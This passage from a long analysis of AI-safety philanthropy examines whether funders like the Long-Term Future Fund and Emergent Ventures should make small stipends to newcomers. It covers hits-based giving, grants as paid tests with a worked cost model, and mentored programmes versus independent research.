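Offering money can also create applicants. Open Philanthropy found that its interest in a cause, including its willingness to fund it, strongly influenced which opportunities it came across. It saw this as a reason for "giving to learn", since a funder sometimes has to make grants to discover what there is to fund. Some of the LTFF's applicants may have worked out a plan only because they knew of a funder who would consider it.

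An open application form doesn't guarantee recipients from outside a funder's own circles, as one LTFF manager observed. Hits-based giving doesn't do much to correct this. Open Philanthropy decided against putting extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles, reasoning that it would lose some of its best chances if it ignored the people whose judgment its staff most trusted. It did require staff to disclose their connections and look for opposing views. In the LTFF's 2019 round, one grant for research on the foundations of AI safety went to a man who had co-founded a software company with the manager who recommended him. The manager disclosed this, and the grant may have been a good one, but the fund could have found him without an open application process.

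### Emergent Ventures

The closest precedent outside AI safety is Emergent Ventures, which the economist Tyler Cowen started in 2018 at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. It funds individuals in almost any field, including teenagers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it had raised more than $4.25 million by May 2019, including $1 million from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation.

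Cowen gave his reasons on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *The philosophy and practicality of Emergent Ventures* (2018). A proposal to a large foundation has to pass several layers of staff, each of which can veto it, and employees rarely help their careers by sending their superiors something strange. Processing a request also costs about the same whatever its size, which discourages small ones. Cowen's remedy was "a single layer of no", with one person deciding everything. He took no salary and had almost no staff, so he could make a very small grant by saying yes.

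The Emergent Ventures application asked for only 1,500 words, as Tyler Cowen explained in Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*. He read every proposal himself and consulted referees when he thought it useful. He didn't expect to make ten times as many grants, because each one required his attention. Instead, he planned for other people to set up competing funds, an idea similar to Manifund's regranting.

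Cowen said in *Philanthropy “Pop-Ups,” Risk-Taking, and the Value of Small Bets* that he expected most of the projects to fail. In The Jolly Swagman Podcast's *Talent Is That Which Is Scarce*, he described a group of winners he had funded, mostly aged 14 to 20, as extraordinarily promising. He wasn't sure he could pick out the best of them, but he would have doubled his bet on every one.

Tyler Cowen's claim to be good at spotting talent has met both praise and derision. Tony Kulesa, a biotechnology investor, argues in an article quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Tyler Cowen, Talent Curator* that Cowen found people whom leading universities and biotech investors had missed or only found later. The economist Arnold Kling wrote in *Emergent Ventures* that he almost spilled his orange juice when Cowen called spotting talent his comparative advantage, since so many people believe the same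 of themselves. Kulesa's comparison is some evidence for Cowen's claim, but it starts from winners Kulesa already admired.

The published results can't settle whether making many small bets works. Emergent Ventures has funded more than 1,000 people, according to George Mason University (2025), which names two successes: one of the first saliva tests for Covid-19, and a start-up whose data analysis identified more than 150,000 prisoners who could safely be released early. The saliva test came through Fast Grants, a programme for pandemic research that presumably paid working scientists rather than beginners. Lists of winners, such as Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 50th cohort* (2025), give names and projects but not outcomes. We can't calculate a success rate from the two named successes, because nobody has said how many others there were.

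Cowen said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he thought small grants were underrated but had no data to show it. He said some projects need the money for equipment and other capital costs, but for many the money itself doesn't matter. If so, any benefit to the winners running those projects came from encouragement or from the reputation that comes with being chosen. Kulesa also lists Cowen's encouragement among the reasons for the programme's success. An AI safety funder who wanted to copy this would need someone whose approval newcomers valued.

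In the same interview, Cowen said that his applicants fell into two distinct groups, and that he should probably reject anyone he was agonising over. The LTFF's managers, by contrast, often had to decide about borderline graduates. Cowen's experience supports making small grants, but not funding lower-ranked applicants.

Emergent Ventures is also an imperfect example of open applications, because anyone could apply but people who knew a previous winner were more likely to hear of it. Cowen promoted it as "something you can win that's not about connections" in George Mason University's *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is* (2021). But he told the American Economic Association that he deliberately didn't advertise, to avoid being inundated, and that people, usually previous winners, recommended projects to him almost every day.

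### Can rare hits excuse any record?

The main objection is that a funder can use this argument to defend any run of failures. Suppose one grant in a thousand produces something worth $50 million. The average grant is then worth $50,000, more than its $30,000 cost, but a funder who makes 100 such grants has about a 90% chance of seeing no success. A funder whose grants are useless would get the same result and could defend it to donors with the same argument.

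The historical examples are subject to survivorship bias, because people remember the Green Revolution and forget the foundations that backed failures. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this in a footnote, but replied that it hadn't drawn its examples from a huge pool, since the philanthropists involved would probably have appeared on short lists of the most prominent funders interested in their issues. That slightly reduces the concern for famous foundations, but not for hundreds of small stipends to unknown people.

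A better reply is that, after some years, a funder should be able to name the people it believes succeeded, say what they did, and compare their number with the number of people it paid. Coefficient Giving does part of this. It names Baker's laboratory and other successes alongside disappointments, such as gene-drive research that has not yet saved lives from malaria and pandemic-preparedness advocacy for which most of the proposed government funding never came. Its staff also forecast the odds that grants will succeed and track the forecasts over time. It won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like, a rule that would be hard for an upskilling grant to meet.

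Any count of successful grants has to include the recipients who stop replying, because those who did well have more reason to reply than those who gave up after two months. Astral Codex Ten, a blog with its own small-grants programme, asks recipients for progress reports and publishes them. When it collected three-year updates from its first cohort and one-year updates from its second, many recipients hadn't replied, some because the request had landed in their spam folders, according to its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*.

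The reply works only if the funder commits early to a test of its bet. Before paying anyone, it could write down what would count as a success, when it will check, and how few successes per hundred grants would persuade it to stop. If it defines success only afterwards, it can nearly always point to a few respectable careers. Without a prior definition, critics and defenders of the LTFF can look at the same recipients and disagree about how many succeeded. But the fund's first upskilling recipients have now had seven years, long enough for a promising career to show, so a lack of visible successes by now would be evidence against the bet.

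## The case for using a grant as a paid test

A funder that makes many small grants may wait years to find out whether they succeeded. If it treats the first grant as a test, it can learn something about each recipient within months and use that to decide whether to offer more. This can work even if most recipients disappoint, as long as the funder can tell the good ones from the rest by the time the money runs out.

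Some of the LTFF's managers reasoned this way. In 2021 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked for help paying its new staff. Bergal assessed two of them, Linch Zhang and Michael Aird, as if they were independent researchers, and wrote in the fund's report that she wanted to pay for a year of their time "to see what they produce". Zhang later became one of the fund's managers. In the same round the fund paid $2,491 to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, whom none of the managers knew, to write about what the evolution of altruism might teach alignment researchers. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher serving as a guest manager, called the grant somewhat speculative, but he liked the proposal and, after talking with Carauleanu, thought he deserved a chance to try.

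The recipient also learns from the test. In June 2023, Bart Bussmann received $9,057 for two months to test whether technical alignment research suited him and to find a direction. He was to write up his reflections at the end. If the work didn't suit him, he would have found out far sooner than in a doctorate.

This kind of learning doesn't depend on anyone else reading the work, but it can mislead. Adam Gleave, another manager, set a fairly high bar for long independent projects because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. Someone who would do well in a team could have a miserable six months alone and wrongly conclude that research is not for them.

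### What the grant itself adds

Successful recipients have passed three filters. They decided to apply, managers selected them, and they performed well on the grant. A funder learns something from each filter, but only the third requires it to pay a stipend.

When a funder reviews its record, it may find that recipients went on to good careers even if their performance on the grants revealed nothing. Someone willing to leave a job for 70 percent of an industry salary is already unusually motivated, and the managers then turned down most applicants. Those two filters alone could explain the recipients' later success.

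To find out whether the grants worked as tests, a funder would have to check whether recipients who did well on a first grant went on to do much better than those who did badly. If both groups later did about equally well, judging their first results didn't help the funder predict who would succeed.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people apply and 10 of them are strong, meaning they would become good safety researchers if supported for long enough. Nobody can tell which 10. A six-month grant costs $40,000, and full support costs $200,000. On the grant, 60 percent of the strong people produce something good, and 15 percent of the others do too, through luck, an easy problem or a helpful collaborator.

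If the funder gives all 100 people the six-month grant, on average 6 of the 10 strong people and 13.5 of the other 90 succeed. The chance that a successful recipient is strong is therefore 6 ÷ 19.5, or about 31 percent, up from 10 percent before the grant. Of the 80.5 people who fail, 4 are strong, or about 5 percent.

The funder then pays the remaining $160,000 only to those who succeeded. The first stage costs $4 million and the second $3.12 million, a total of $7.12 million, or about $1.19 million for each of the 6 strong people who receive full support. Giving all 100 people $200,000 from the start would have cost $20 million and supported 10 strong people, or $2.0 million each.

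The saving depends on how differently the two groups perform. If only 40 percent of the strong people and 25 percent of the others pass, 26.5 people pass, of whom 4 are strong. The cost per strong person is then about $2.06 million, so the funder would have done slightly better to skip the test. With 25 percent of the others passing, at least 41 percent of the strong people must pass for the test to pay for itself. If 15 percent of the others pass, about 34 percent is enough.

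| What the funder does | People who receive the full $200,000 | Strong people among them | Total cost | Cost per strong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports all 100 in full | 100 | 10 | $20.0 million | $2.0 million |
| $40,000 test, passed by 60% of the strong and 15% of the rest | 19.5 | 6 | $7.12 million | $1.19 million |
| $40,000 test, passed by 40% and 25% | 26.5 | 4 | $8.24 million | $2.06 million |
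| $10,000 test, passed by 40% and 25% | 26.5 | 4 | $6.04 million | $1.51 million |

The last row shows that a poor test can still be worthwhile if it is cheap. Two months probably reveal less than six, but Bussmann's two months cost a little less than $10,000, so they didn't have to reveal much to be worth funding.

The example assumes that the funder can't tell applicants apart beforehand. Suppose its managers can, and first reject half of the applicants while keeping 8 of the 10 strong ones. Supporting all of the remaining 50 would cost $1.25 million per strong person. Testing them first, at the original pass rates of 60 and 15 percent, would cost about $790,000 per strong person. The test still saves money, but less than before, because the managers have already done some of the sorting. The example doesn't show how well real managers sort applicants before any grant, but the better they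 are at it, the less they need the test.

### The strong people who fail

The test in the second row saves money partly by dropping 4 of the 10 strong people. They may have chosen a problem that turned out to be impossible, fallen ill, or needed three months just to learn the tools. Their test results look the same as those of the 76.5 others who failed.

Supporting everyone costs $12.88 million more than testing first and finds 4 more strong researchers, at about $3.2 million each. A funder that values a strong researcher at less than that should test first and accept missing those 4. A funder that values one at $5 million and has the money should support everyone, even though testing first costs less per person.

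The funder could also renew people whose first results are unclear. It would then keep more of the strong people but also spend more on the rest. Even in the good version of the test, about 69 percent of the follow-on money goes to people who aren't strong.

The 4 strong people who fail still had six paid months, and some of them will find another way into the field. In the calculation, failing lowers the chance that someone is strong only from 10 to 5 percent, but a person who has just spent six months on a failed project is likely to see it as much stronger evidence that they aren't good enough.

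### Whether real grants leave something to judge

The example needs a result that the funder can judge as good or bad, and even a very small independent-research grant can produce one. Joshua Clymer's $1,500 grant led to a published paper and a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. According to Zhang and colleagues, he and his co-authors found that reward models, the systems that score another model's answers during training, don't learn by themselves to check whether an answer follows the instructions. They tend to give higher scores to answers that resemble internet text. The finding was discouraging for the approach, but the work still showed that Clymer could carry out an experiment and report it.

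Upskilling grants can leave less to judge, though some included a task. Amritanshu Prasad received $7,971 for six months of study, which included writing a clear summary of an introductory alignment course. An anonymous mathematician received $5,300 for three months to move into AI safety and planned to replicate an interpretability paper. A replication works well as a test because the manager knows roughly what the answer should be. If a recipient only reads and takes courses, a funder may have little evidence beyond the recipient's own account.

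Visible results can also be hard to grade. Logan Smith, whose stipend the LTFF kept renewing, was on a team that used sparse autoencoders to find patterns inside language models that people can interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. Zhang considered this line of work, by independent researchers and the AI company Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023.

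A senior figure in technical AI safety who saw a draft of that assessment strongly disagreed. They thought Anthropic's version was much more valuable because, unlike the independent work, it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but said he lacked the expertise to settle it. If experts can disagree this much about a prominent result, a part-time manager will sometimes misjudge a beginner's first write-up.

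### Whether six months is long enough

Smith's grants also show how long a test can take. His January 2022 grant was for building language-model tools for alignment researchers, and another that September was for studying how a model's values form during training. The work on sparse autoencoders that the managers later highlighted came after that, so a funder that judged him only on his first six months would not have seen it. Within two years, he had received about $160,000 from the fund.

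Hoagy Cunningham, who is first author on the sparse autoencoder paper, also changed direction and found his subject while the fund was already paying him. In October 2022 the fund gave him $20,000 for six months of research on preventing AI systems from hiding messages in their internal representations. A year later it gave him $35,923, partly to draft the sparse autoencoder paper.

The useful part of a six-month grant is also shorter than six months. Because the fund takes nearly two months on average to reply, someone who wants no gap in income has to apply for the next grant about four months into the first. A beginner might spend two of those four months learning the tools.

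A good result can also show that someone is able without showing what they will work on later. In 2021 the fund renewed a grant to an anonymous doctoral student at Oxford, adding $41,869. Since the first grant the student had published at a leading machine-learning conference and shared first authorship of a paper in *Science* on government measures against Covid-19. Gleave thought this matched or exceeded the record of similar students, but none of it was aimed directly at the long-term future. He saw about a 25 percent chance that the student would not switch to more relevant work within three years, and said he would regret the grant if that happened.

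### Whether a second decision follows

A test saves money only if the funder acts on the result. The clearest example of a funder planning to do so is a grant to Josh Jacobson, who asked for $106,000 to study practical ways of making people in the field safer and more productive, such as improving air quality. A committee with members from several funders, including EA Funds, split the money into two payments of $53,000 and made the second conditional on a satisfactory progress report at six months. The LTFF paid half of each.

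The fund more often left it to recipients to apply again, and some did. It paid Maximilian Kaufmann $7,000 in April 2022 for alignment research and $20,000 that November, during a year meant partly to test fit. In March 2023 it paid him $45,000 to work for nine months with Owain Evans, an established alignment researcher, and others. Amrita Nair received $1,000 for three months of study and later $5,000 to work on an experiment that Hubinger had proposed. In both cases the amounts rose as the work became more specific, as one would expect if each grant is a test for the next.

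The fund's published lists show that about fifteen people who received money for AI safety study or research between January 2022 and April 2023 were funded again in the following eleven months. Most were independent researchers. Jonathan Ng is the only named upskilling recipient who clearly reappears. He received $16,000 in August 2022 to learn machine learning for alignment, and $32,650 in May 2023 to continue a project he had begun at MATS.

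The comparison leaves out anonymous recipients, people who found jobs and people who went to another funder, so it is weak evidence of how many did well. But it suggests that the LTFF itself seldom made a second decision about someone it had paid to study. MATS probably tested Ng more thoroughly than his first grant did, since he worked with a mentor there.

The higher funding bar also made any second funding decision harder to interpret. After 2022 the fund could turn down a recipient who had done exactly what it had hoped for, only because it had less money.

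### Alexander Turner's grants

The LTFF's grants to Alexander Turner are the best documented case of a funder starting small and paying more as the recipient produced work. His research began with impact measures, which are ways of penalising an AI system for unintended side effects.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $30,000 | Work towards a thesis on limiting what AI systems try to do |
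| September 2020 | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power over their environment |
| Spring 2021 | $30,000 | A formal account of avoiding side effects |
| 2022 | $31,500 | Supplement to a research fellowship |
| March 2023 | $115,411 | Team of five, led by Turner, on steering a model through its internal activity |
| April 2023 | $220,000, approved | A full year's stipend |

Oliver Habryka recommended the first of these even though he thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment. He liked that Turner had read and reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, asked for feedback early, and started on important sub-problems without waiting to master the whole field. Habryka also spoke to researchers he trusted who were excited about the work, and said he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one, without hearing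 from them.

By September 2020 Habryka was happy with the quality of Turner's work and was "substantially more open" to learning something from impact measures. By 2023 he still disagreed with most of Turner's choices of direction, including his newer work, but he considered the grants probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Within each direction, Turner had done careful work and found more of interest than Habryka expected. Habryka also thought it more important to reward someone whose work showed him he had been partly wrong than to fund work whose effects he could already predict.

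By this reasoning, a grant can test the funder's opinions as well as the recipient. If Habryka had paid only for directions he believed in, Turner's results could not have changed his mind about impact measures. Hubinger took a similar position when he recommended funding John Wentworth in 2021. He thought researchers who had done good work deserved "a sort of tenure", so they could follow their own judgement even when others had doubts. A successful first grant would move a newcomer towards that freedom.

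The sequence fits the example well in some respects. The fund spent $121,500 on Turner over four small grants before it agreed to a full salary. In the example, someone who passes two such tests has a 64 percent chance of being strong, and someone who passes three has about an 88 percent chance.

But that calculation assumes that each test gives new evidence, and Turner's renewals weren't entirely independent. Habryka wrote in 2021 that he hadn't investigated the third application in much more detail because he had already examined the first two. This is a sensible use of a part-time manager's time, but it means that an early impression can carry over into later decisions.

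Turner was also a doctoral student when the grants began, and he had already made original contributions to his subfield. The fund therefore already had evidence that he could do research, and his university was testing him at the same time. Every test of him also came out well. The example implies that for each person like him, there are others who were equally strong but stopped after one disappointing grant, and nobody writes up their grant histories.

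### Whether the result reaches anyone else

Most small funders can't pay for both stages alone. The Transformative AI Fund's starting money would pay for about 25 tests at $40,000 each and leave nothing for the people who passed. Full support on the scale of the example is also above the fund's usual grant size, so another funder or an employer would normally have to provide it, and they would need to know how the test went.

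The results of a grant don't always reach other funders. In 2021, Daniel Eth, a guest manager, recommended a third grant, of $80,401, to Tegan McCaslin, mainly because of what she had produced on the first two, including a report comparing how primate and bird brains are built, as a clue to what intelligence requires. He thought her research had received less attention than it deserved and that many people who would find it useful didn't know it existed. Other funders may not have known how good her work was, even though the funder that had paid for it did.

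Habryka noticed the same problem at AI Safety Camp, which the fund supported and where newcomers try out research together. Every participant in its second camp produced something, such as a write-up or a code repository. As far as he could see, no alignment researcher had commented on any of it, perhaps because most of it took a long time to understand. A short, clear summary at the top of each piece would probably have helped the participants more than another month of work.

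Some grantees also ask for privacy. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 25 of the fund's grantees, who received $790,251, asked it to leave their names out of its reports. Another 13, who received $529,819, asked for no public report. Both groups can still show their work to employers, but another funder can't look them up and ask how they did.

Much of what the LTFF learned about its recipients was never written down for others. Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. Those who still make grants can use what they remember. The applications that the fund passed on to Lightcone Commons describe what people hope to do next, but they may not include a manager's view of how the last grant went.

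EA Funds lists tracking outcomes and coordinating with other funders among the advantages of giving through a fund. It plans to publish quarterly reports on the new fund's grants, including an assessment of their impact. First grants would be more useful as tests if those reports included individual results, even disappointing ones.

Even then, other funders may not want to rely on the results. Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy while she was a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), warned readers of the fund's 2021 report that whether someone had an LTFF grant did not indicate how likely they were to get money from Open Philanthropy. She repeated the warning in 2023.

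Her warning applies to how the fund selects recipients, but anyone can read a paper that a recipient writes on the grant and judge it for themselves. A newcomer who hopes a first grant will lead to a larger one from another funder should therefore expect little from the grant's name and put the effort into something a stranger can check in an hour.

Separate judgements do help people who fail the first test unfairly. If every funder treated the LTFF's refusal to renew as final, the four strong people who failed in the example could not get funding anywhere. Instead they can apply elsewhere, though the next funder may have to spend another $40,000 to find out what they can do.

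## The case for funding proven people, supervised places or organisations instead

Instead of paying $40,000 to test someone, a funder could sometimes learn nearly as much for free from work the person has already done. It could also spend the money on a place in a programme, where a mentor sees the newcomer's work every week, or on an organisation that might then hire several people.

### Work before money

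Someone curious about AI safety can start without a grant, because curricula are free online and a small experiment needs little computing power. A funder who waits until the applicant has finished a project can judge that project, as Thomas Larsen did with Joseph Bloom's work on circuits. People who lose interest early drop out before anyone has paid them a stipend. Waiting for finished work also helps outsiders, because their work counts regardless of whom they know.

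The difficulty is that people need many hours of study to prove themselves. Jay Bailey, a software engineer in Australia, received $79,120 from the LTFF in June 2022 to study machine learning and alignment. He had never worked in machine learning and was halfway through an online course. In *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant*, he reports studying for about 20 hours a week, less in bad weeks and up to 30 in good ones, or roughly 430 hours over five months. Someone with a full-time job and eight free hours a week would need about a year to match that, and someone who also looks after children might never manage it. If a funder insists on seeing the results of that much study first, it will select for spare time and savings as well as ability. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* makes a similar complaint, that people good enough to get a grant must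 already have spent a lot of time studying.

Demanding early results can also hinder learning. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is a software developer's account of four years spent trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan. He focused from the start on producing results and getting hired, and a single job application could take him a week. He came to think this focus was probably his biggest strategic mistake, and that if he had spent the first two or three years on the basics of machine learning, he would have produced results much faster once he had funding. He later softened this view, writing that projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area instead of starting from scratch each time.

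People who need an income could instead work for a year or two as machine-learning engineers at ordinary companies before joining a safety team. A commenter on the developer's post suggested that, for most people, this would make very little difference to their overall impact, and the developer agreed that he should have considered it. The employer pays for the training, but this route is open only to people who can get such a job, and it would do less for someone drawn to theory or governance.

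A funder can get much of the benefit of requiring applicants to show work first by asking for something small, such as a clear summary of one paper or a partial replication. Most people with jobs could finish that over a few weekends. It would separate applicants who have started from those who only like the idea, though it wouldn't prove that someone is a good researcher.

### Working alone

Marius Hobbhahn, who did independent research alongside his doctorate for about a year, explains in *Some advice on independent research* why people get less done alone. Independent researchers have to choose the question, plan the project, keep themselves working and notice their own mistakes. Doctoral students and junior employees learn these skills from the people around them. Hobbhahn sees something close to a paradox, since institutions often want to hire people who already have the skills, and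 people who lack them are unlikely to do good research alone.

Hobbhahn also describes how he thinks a typical solo project goes. The researcher proposes a plausible idea, wins a grant and makes some early progress. Then an obstacle turns out to be bigger than expected, so they shrink the project, find it is still too ambitious, and move to a smaller question. When the money runs out, they publish something unfinished. People are kind about it, but the researcher is disappointed and moves on. He thinks joining a programme is "almost surely better" than working alone when its subject overlaps with the person's interests.

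The developer in Kagoshima received about $5,000 a month from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for nine months in 2019. He came up with 23 possible research projects, chose one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time and ran experiments. His results weren't strong enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and he hadn't built relationships with people who could vouch for him. The LTFF and another fund then turned him down. When a commenter asked what would have helped, he described a patient mentor, available for a weekly call, who would have seen that he lacked a foundation and told him to spend a year or two studying whatever he enjoyed.

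Other accounts also mention a lack of feedback. *My first year in AI alignment* describes getting almost none and treating the absence of praise as weak evidence of doing a bad job, while hearing from everyone that research is hard and good results are rare. *So you want to contribute to AI governance research* recounts planning a whole project before learning that someone at an organisation was already working on nearly the same topic. That work was unpublished, and none of the experts consulted knew about it. The account says no individual was at fault, but someone inside an organisation is more likely to hear about such work.

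Bailey's five months of study went well, but he wasn't really studying alone. He used part of the grant to pay for tutors, and he discussed an alignment course with a group every week. He also asked people at the laboratories where he hoped to work what he needed to know, and their answers let him skip a lot of mathematics he had expected to learn first. The study helped him get a place at MATS.

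By his own account in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he got little done there. His goal had been to get into MATS, so he applied to a wide range of mentors and ended up with work that didn't excite him, and his projects weren't ready when he arrived. He then accepted six months of funding for interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, and discovered that he was poorly suited to it.

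Bailey became useful when he began doing engineering tasks for Bloom, whose research he was supposed to be sharing. He reasoned that Bloom was five times as productive as he was at research but only twice as productive at engineering, so he could do two hours of engineering to free Bloom for an hour of research that would have taken Bailey five. At the end of the year the British government's AI safety task force hired Bailey. His informal arrangement with another grant recipient had helped him more than a formal mentor at MATS, and it had taken him most of a year to find.

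These accounts can't show how often solo work fails, because people who write about their careers are not a random sample. But they suggest a cheap improvement. An upskilling grant could include a few thousand dollars for a tutor, or a funder could ask each applicant to name someone who has agreed to read their work once a month.

### What a mentored place costs

A supervised place need not cost much more than a stipend. In March 2023 the LTFF gave $100,000 to PIBBSS, a summer research fellowship, to host six additional people, or about $16,700 each. A year earlier it paid $68,750 for a fellowship in European technology policy with about ten trainees, or roughly $6,900 each. The fund's upskilling grants in the same period averaged about $22,000, and its independent-research stipends about $44,000.

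The PIBBSS figure makes programmes look cheaper than they are, because the cost of adding a sixth or seventh fellow leaves out most of the staff and administration. Doubling it to allow for overheads gives about $33,000, which is between the two averages for solo grants. The summer place is also shorter than many of the grants, so a month of mentoring probably costs more than a month of working alone.

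The value of mentors' time is harder to estimate. An established researcher who spends three hours a week on a fellow for ten weeks gives up most of a working week, which may be worth far more than the salary paid for it. Even so, regular supervision is worth that time if it saves a newcomer from spending two months on a hopeless question.

MATS reports that about 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. But people who win a place at MATS are likely to do well anyway, and none of seventeen leading programmes has published a comparison with the applicants it rejected. The evidence for supervision therefore comes mostly from people who have tried both supervised and independent work, and from what is known about learning in other fields, where almost nobody trains researchers by giving them a stipend to work alone.

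### People the programmes leave out

A newcomer can't just choose a mentored place over a solo grant, because many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Someone with a 3 percent chance at each of five programmes would have about a 14 percent chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent. But programmes look for similar things, so the real chance is probably lower for a typical applicant and higher for a strong one.

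Selectors also make mistakes. A programme with thousands of applications can give each one only a few minutes, and a rejected applicant may have been nearly as good as those who got in. Some fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, which suggests they would rather leave a place empty than take a risk. A small grant is one of the few options for the people these programmes reject.

Jobs are also scarce. In late 2025 MATS Research, the organisation that runs MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people able to supervise others, which leads organisations to hire only those who need very little supervision. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or an endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they knew. This explains why employers like fellowships, where a mentor watches someone work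 for months. Someone who studies alone for six months has no such mentor to vouch for them. Hobbhahn warns independent researchers that by default they finish with nothing to show, not even a certificate, and have to create the evidence themselves.

One finding from the interviews favours independent work. Employers said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. A person who has chosen a question and carried it through alone has shown that they can work independently, but this is a hard test that many people who would make good employees would fail.

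Some research areas have very few people who can supervise newcomers. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a tiny programme in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. The organiser accepted three of 14 applicants, with a fourth fellow joining from an earlier project, and wished there had been more money to give out. Some of the rejected applicants knew too little mathematics, some had interests too far from the organiser's, and some were already too advanced to gain anything from the organiser's help. A stipend would have been more useful to this last group than a place on the programme.

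John Wentworth makes a more positive case for independence in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He set his own research agenda, expected to earn about $90,000 that year, and spent about a day on each grant application. He published most of his work on public forums and felt free of the distractions of academia. Hobbhahn names him as a good example of someone whose agenda no existing group was pursuing, and also thinks independence suits people whose families or other commitments rule out a full-time job. Unlike Wentworth, though, most recipients of upskilling grants lack a research agenda.

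Grants and programmes also support each other. The LTFF gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to study a branch of alignment theory before she started at MATS, and Bailey's study prepared him for the programme. The fund also paid participants to continue their projects after MATS. Matt MacDermott received $24,000 for three months and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi received $32,000 for four months under two mentors, which is $8,000 a month each. Without this funding, a promising project might have stopped when the programme ended, because MATS, unlike an internship, doesn't place participants in an organisation that can hire them.

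The follow-on grants are the easiest to defend against critics of solo work, because the recipients had already shown what they could do under supervision and some kept their mentors. They provide less evidence about whether a funder should pay someone who has never done a project and knows nobody who could guide one.

### What the field lacks

Programmes reject most applicants but still produce many graduates. A rough estimate from spring 2026 put the number of people finishing AI safety research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. If each senior researcher could supervise four of them, employing them all would take 500 to 625 senior researchers who supervised nobody else. The organisations in the MATS Research interviews were already short of such researchers. A grant that prepares one more beginner for the same jobs may therefore mostly add to the competition for them.

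The Transformative AI Fund's preference for founders rests on a similar view, and EA Funds thinks the shortage of organisations will matter more as new money arrives. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what philanthropists intend to spend, with much of the early money going to AI itself. EA Funds wants to fund founders now because organisations are needed to turn that money into salaries and projects, and they take time to build. It also used this argument to raise money for the new fund, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

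Stipends also don't scale well. In a comment on *Why I'm not yet a full time technical alignment researcher*, a software engineer pointed out that the LTFF had given away about $10 million in the previous year. At $100,000 per person, that would support only about 100 independent researchers worldwide, even if the fund paid for nothing else. The 2026 graduates alone would be more than twenty times that number. A stipend also has to be renewed every year, whereas an organisation can find other donors, sell its services or win government contracts, and keep employing people after its first funder leaves.

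Funding proven people directly helps with the shortage of supervisors. Wentworth mentored many MATS participants, with what Hobbhahn called great outcomes. His $180,000 stipend for 2022 would have paid for about eight average upskilling grants, but each of those beginners would have needed a mentor, while his stipend partly paid for him to mentor others.

There are good replies to these arguments. Founders and supervisors were once beginners, sometimes not long before they took on those roles. Hobbhahn received $30,103 from the LTFF in February 2022 for research on AI safety, later took part in MATS, and went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He credits MATS, rather than the earlier grant, with Apollo's existence. Still, Apollo did not exist at the start of 2022, so a funder who backed only organisations could not have funded it then. The evidence for a shortage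 of founders is also thin. It consists mostly of anecdotes about organisations that couldn't find a leader, and nobody seems to know how many AI safety organisations start each year or how many survive.

If EA Funds is right about the coming money, the objection to small stipends is also weaker. When funders have more money than good places to put it, giving a beginner $20,000 takes very little away from organisations. The grant does use the time of grantmakers and mentors, who are both in short supply. Someone studying alone takes almost none of a mentor's time, so solo study works badly for them but remains possible when every supervised place is full. Hobbhahn worried that independent research would become the standard answer whenever organisations had no room, wasting some people's talent and discouraging others so much that they left the field.

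"Junior people" is also too broad a category. The field has many young technical researchers but is short of information security specialists, experienced operations staff, and people who understand both AI and government. MATS Research's interviewees said that much of what a policy job requires can't be learned by reading, because it involves knowing how agencies and legislatures really behave. Internships teach this, but many pay little or nothing.

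Small grants can also help unproven people move into policy and security work. The LTFF paid one anonymous person $12,600 to do a three-month internship in policy advocacy, another $12,000 to live on for two months before joining an American think tank, and a third $8,589 for a professional course in computer security. In the first two cases an institution supplied the training and the fund covered living costs. A funder who thinks the field has enough young researchers could still support unproven people by making more grants like these.

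### If AI systems do the junior work

Months of self-study are less valuable if the skills they teach will soon be in less demand. The people MATS Research interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, as AI systems take over writing code and running experiments. Some teams at leading AI companies said the way they work had already changed completely in three years. They also found that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools, because they notice and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

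The standard upskilling plan, in which a recipient spends six months learning to reproduce known algorithms, seems to train people for the work most likely to disappear. The interviewees expected to need people with "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance. That is hard to learn from a textbook, and the accounts by people who worked alone suggest it is also hard to learn without feedback.

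But the same interviews also offer reasons to continue. In late 2025, technical employers still strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments for somebody else's research agenda. They also still wanted deeper training in machine learning, of the kind that intensive courses provide. Today's senior engineers learned to catch an AI system's mistakes by writing a lot of code themselves, and if beginners stop doing that, it isn't clear who will check the machines in ten years. AI tools might also act as a patient tutor for someone studying alone, though the interviews didn't cover that.

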